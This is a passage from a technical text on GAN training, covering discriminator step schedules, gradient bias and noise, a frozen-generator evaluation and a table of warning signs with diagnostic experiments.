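With a warm start, the estimate for a strongly concave discriminator was about 2.2 kappa steps per generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues used one step, Mallasto and colleagues used five, and Stanczuk and colleagues give ten as a typical upper limit. Five steps are enough by this estimate only if kappa is below 2.3, and ten only if it is below 4.5. Korotin and colleagues trained their gradient-penalty critics for 20,000 iterations on a fixed pair of image distributions. Those critics started from random weights, so the iteration count is not directly comparable to the warm-start estimate, but it suggests a much larger kappa.

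When the generator and discriminator take one step each, the proof by Lin and colleagues uses a step-size ratio of 16 (kappa + 1)^2. This ratio is at least 64, so equal step sizes never meet the proof's conditions.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues prove that, for a linear discriminator, alternating updates with equal learning rates and a fixed number of discriminator steps cannot keep the discriminator optimal on its training samples. This suggests that no fixed schedule may be enough without a penalty. For example, a discriminator that must keep its scores for one real and one generated point at least 0.5 apart needs a slope of at least 5 when the points are 0.1 apart, and at least 50 when they are 0.01 apart. The optimal weights therefore move faster and faster as the generator improves, whereas the warm-start argument assumes that they move at most kappa times as far as theta. Training the discriminator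 faster makes this worse. In their synthetic experiment, gradients kept exploding under two-time-scale training but exploded only occasionally without it. They recommend penalising any slope at points between real and generated samples, which pushes the discriminator towards the flat optimum as the two distributions merge.

Recent GAN papers report sample quality more often than gradient quality. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* attributes recent improvements mainly to architecture and training-loop design. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, its own loss reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 44.2, compared with 60.0 for a Wasserstein GAN with the same architecture, optimiser and gradient penalty. (This score compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better.) The comparison does not show whether the new objective is better or the old one suffered more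 bias. Running the frozen-generator test on both models could distinguish these explanations. The test also applies to one-step generators distilled from diffusion models if their training loss includes a discriminator.

The paper proposes a frozen-generator evaluation, which fits a separate classifier to estimate the smallest possible error in telling real from generated samples. With M fresh samples, half real and half generated, the estimate's standard deviation is at most 1/(4 sqrt(M)), or 0.0025 for M = 10,000. For any M, the bias can be as large as half the classifier's average error in the density ratio. A gradient measured with a long-trained copy of the discriminator can also be biased, and resampling reduces only its noise.

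### Warning signs

Several symptoms of a failing run point to a particular assumption, and a cheap experiment can often confirm the suspicion.

| Sign | Assumption in doubt | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator improves | Phi has a useful slope | Compare the norms of r and g; if r is far smaller, change the loss or add noise to the discriminator's inputs |
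| Gradients spike, or the variance estimate grows with the number of batches | Finite variance, fixed smoothness constants | Add a gradient penalty and measure again |
| Losses and samples cycle | Strong concavity in phi, or a slow enough generator | Cut the generator's step size fourfold |
| The gradient norm reaches a plateau that longer training does not lower | Small bias and small noise | Halve the generator's step size |
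| The discriminator does much better on its training images than on held-out ones | A gap measured on samples equals the true gap | Train the copy on held-out data |
| The loss improves but the samples do not | Phi measures what the user wants | Change the transport cost or the features it compares |

When the average squared norm of r plateaus, halving the step size helps separate noise from bias, because the noise term is proportional to the step size. Suppose the plateau is at 0.030 and falls to 0.025 once training settles again at the smaller step size. Noise then made up 0.010 of the original value, and bias made up the remaining 0.020. If extra discriminator steps lower the bias, the cause was too little discriminator training. If they don't, the likely causes are a generator loss that differs from the discriminator's or a penalty term missing from the generator's update. A shortage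 of real data may not appear in this plateau at all unless the copy trains on held-out images.

If cycling parameters converge after the fourfold cut, as they did in the toy GAN with mu = 0.1, the generator was only moving too fast. If the swings only halve, as they do with mu = 0 and a bounded critic weight, the run needs a penalty on the critic.
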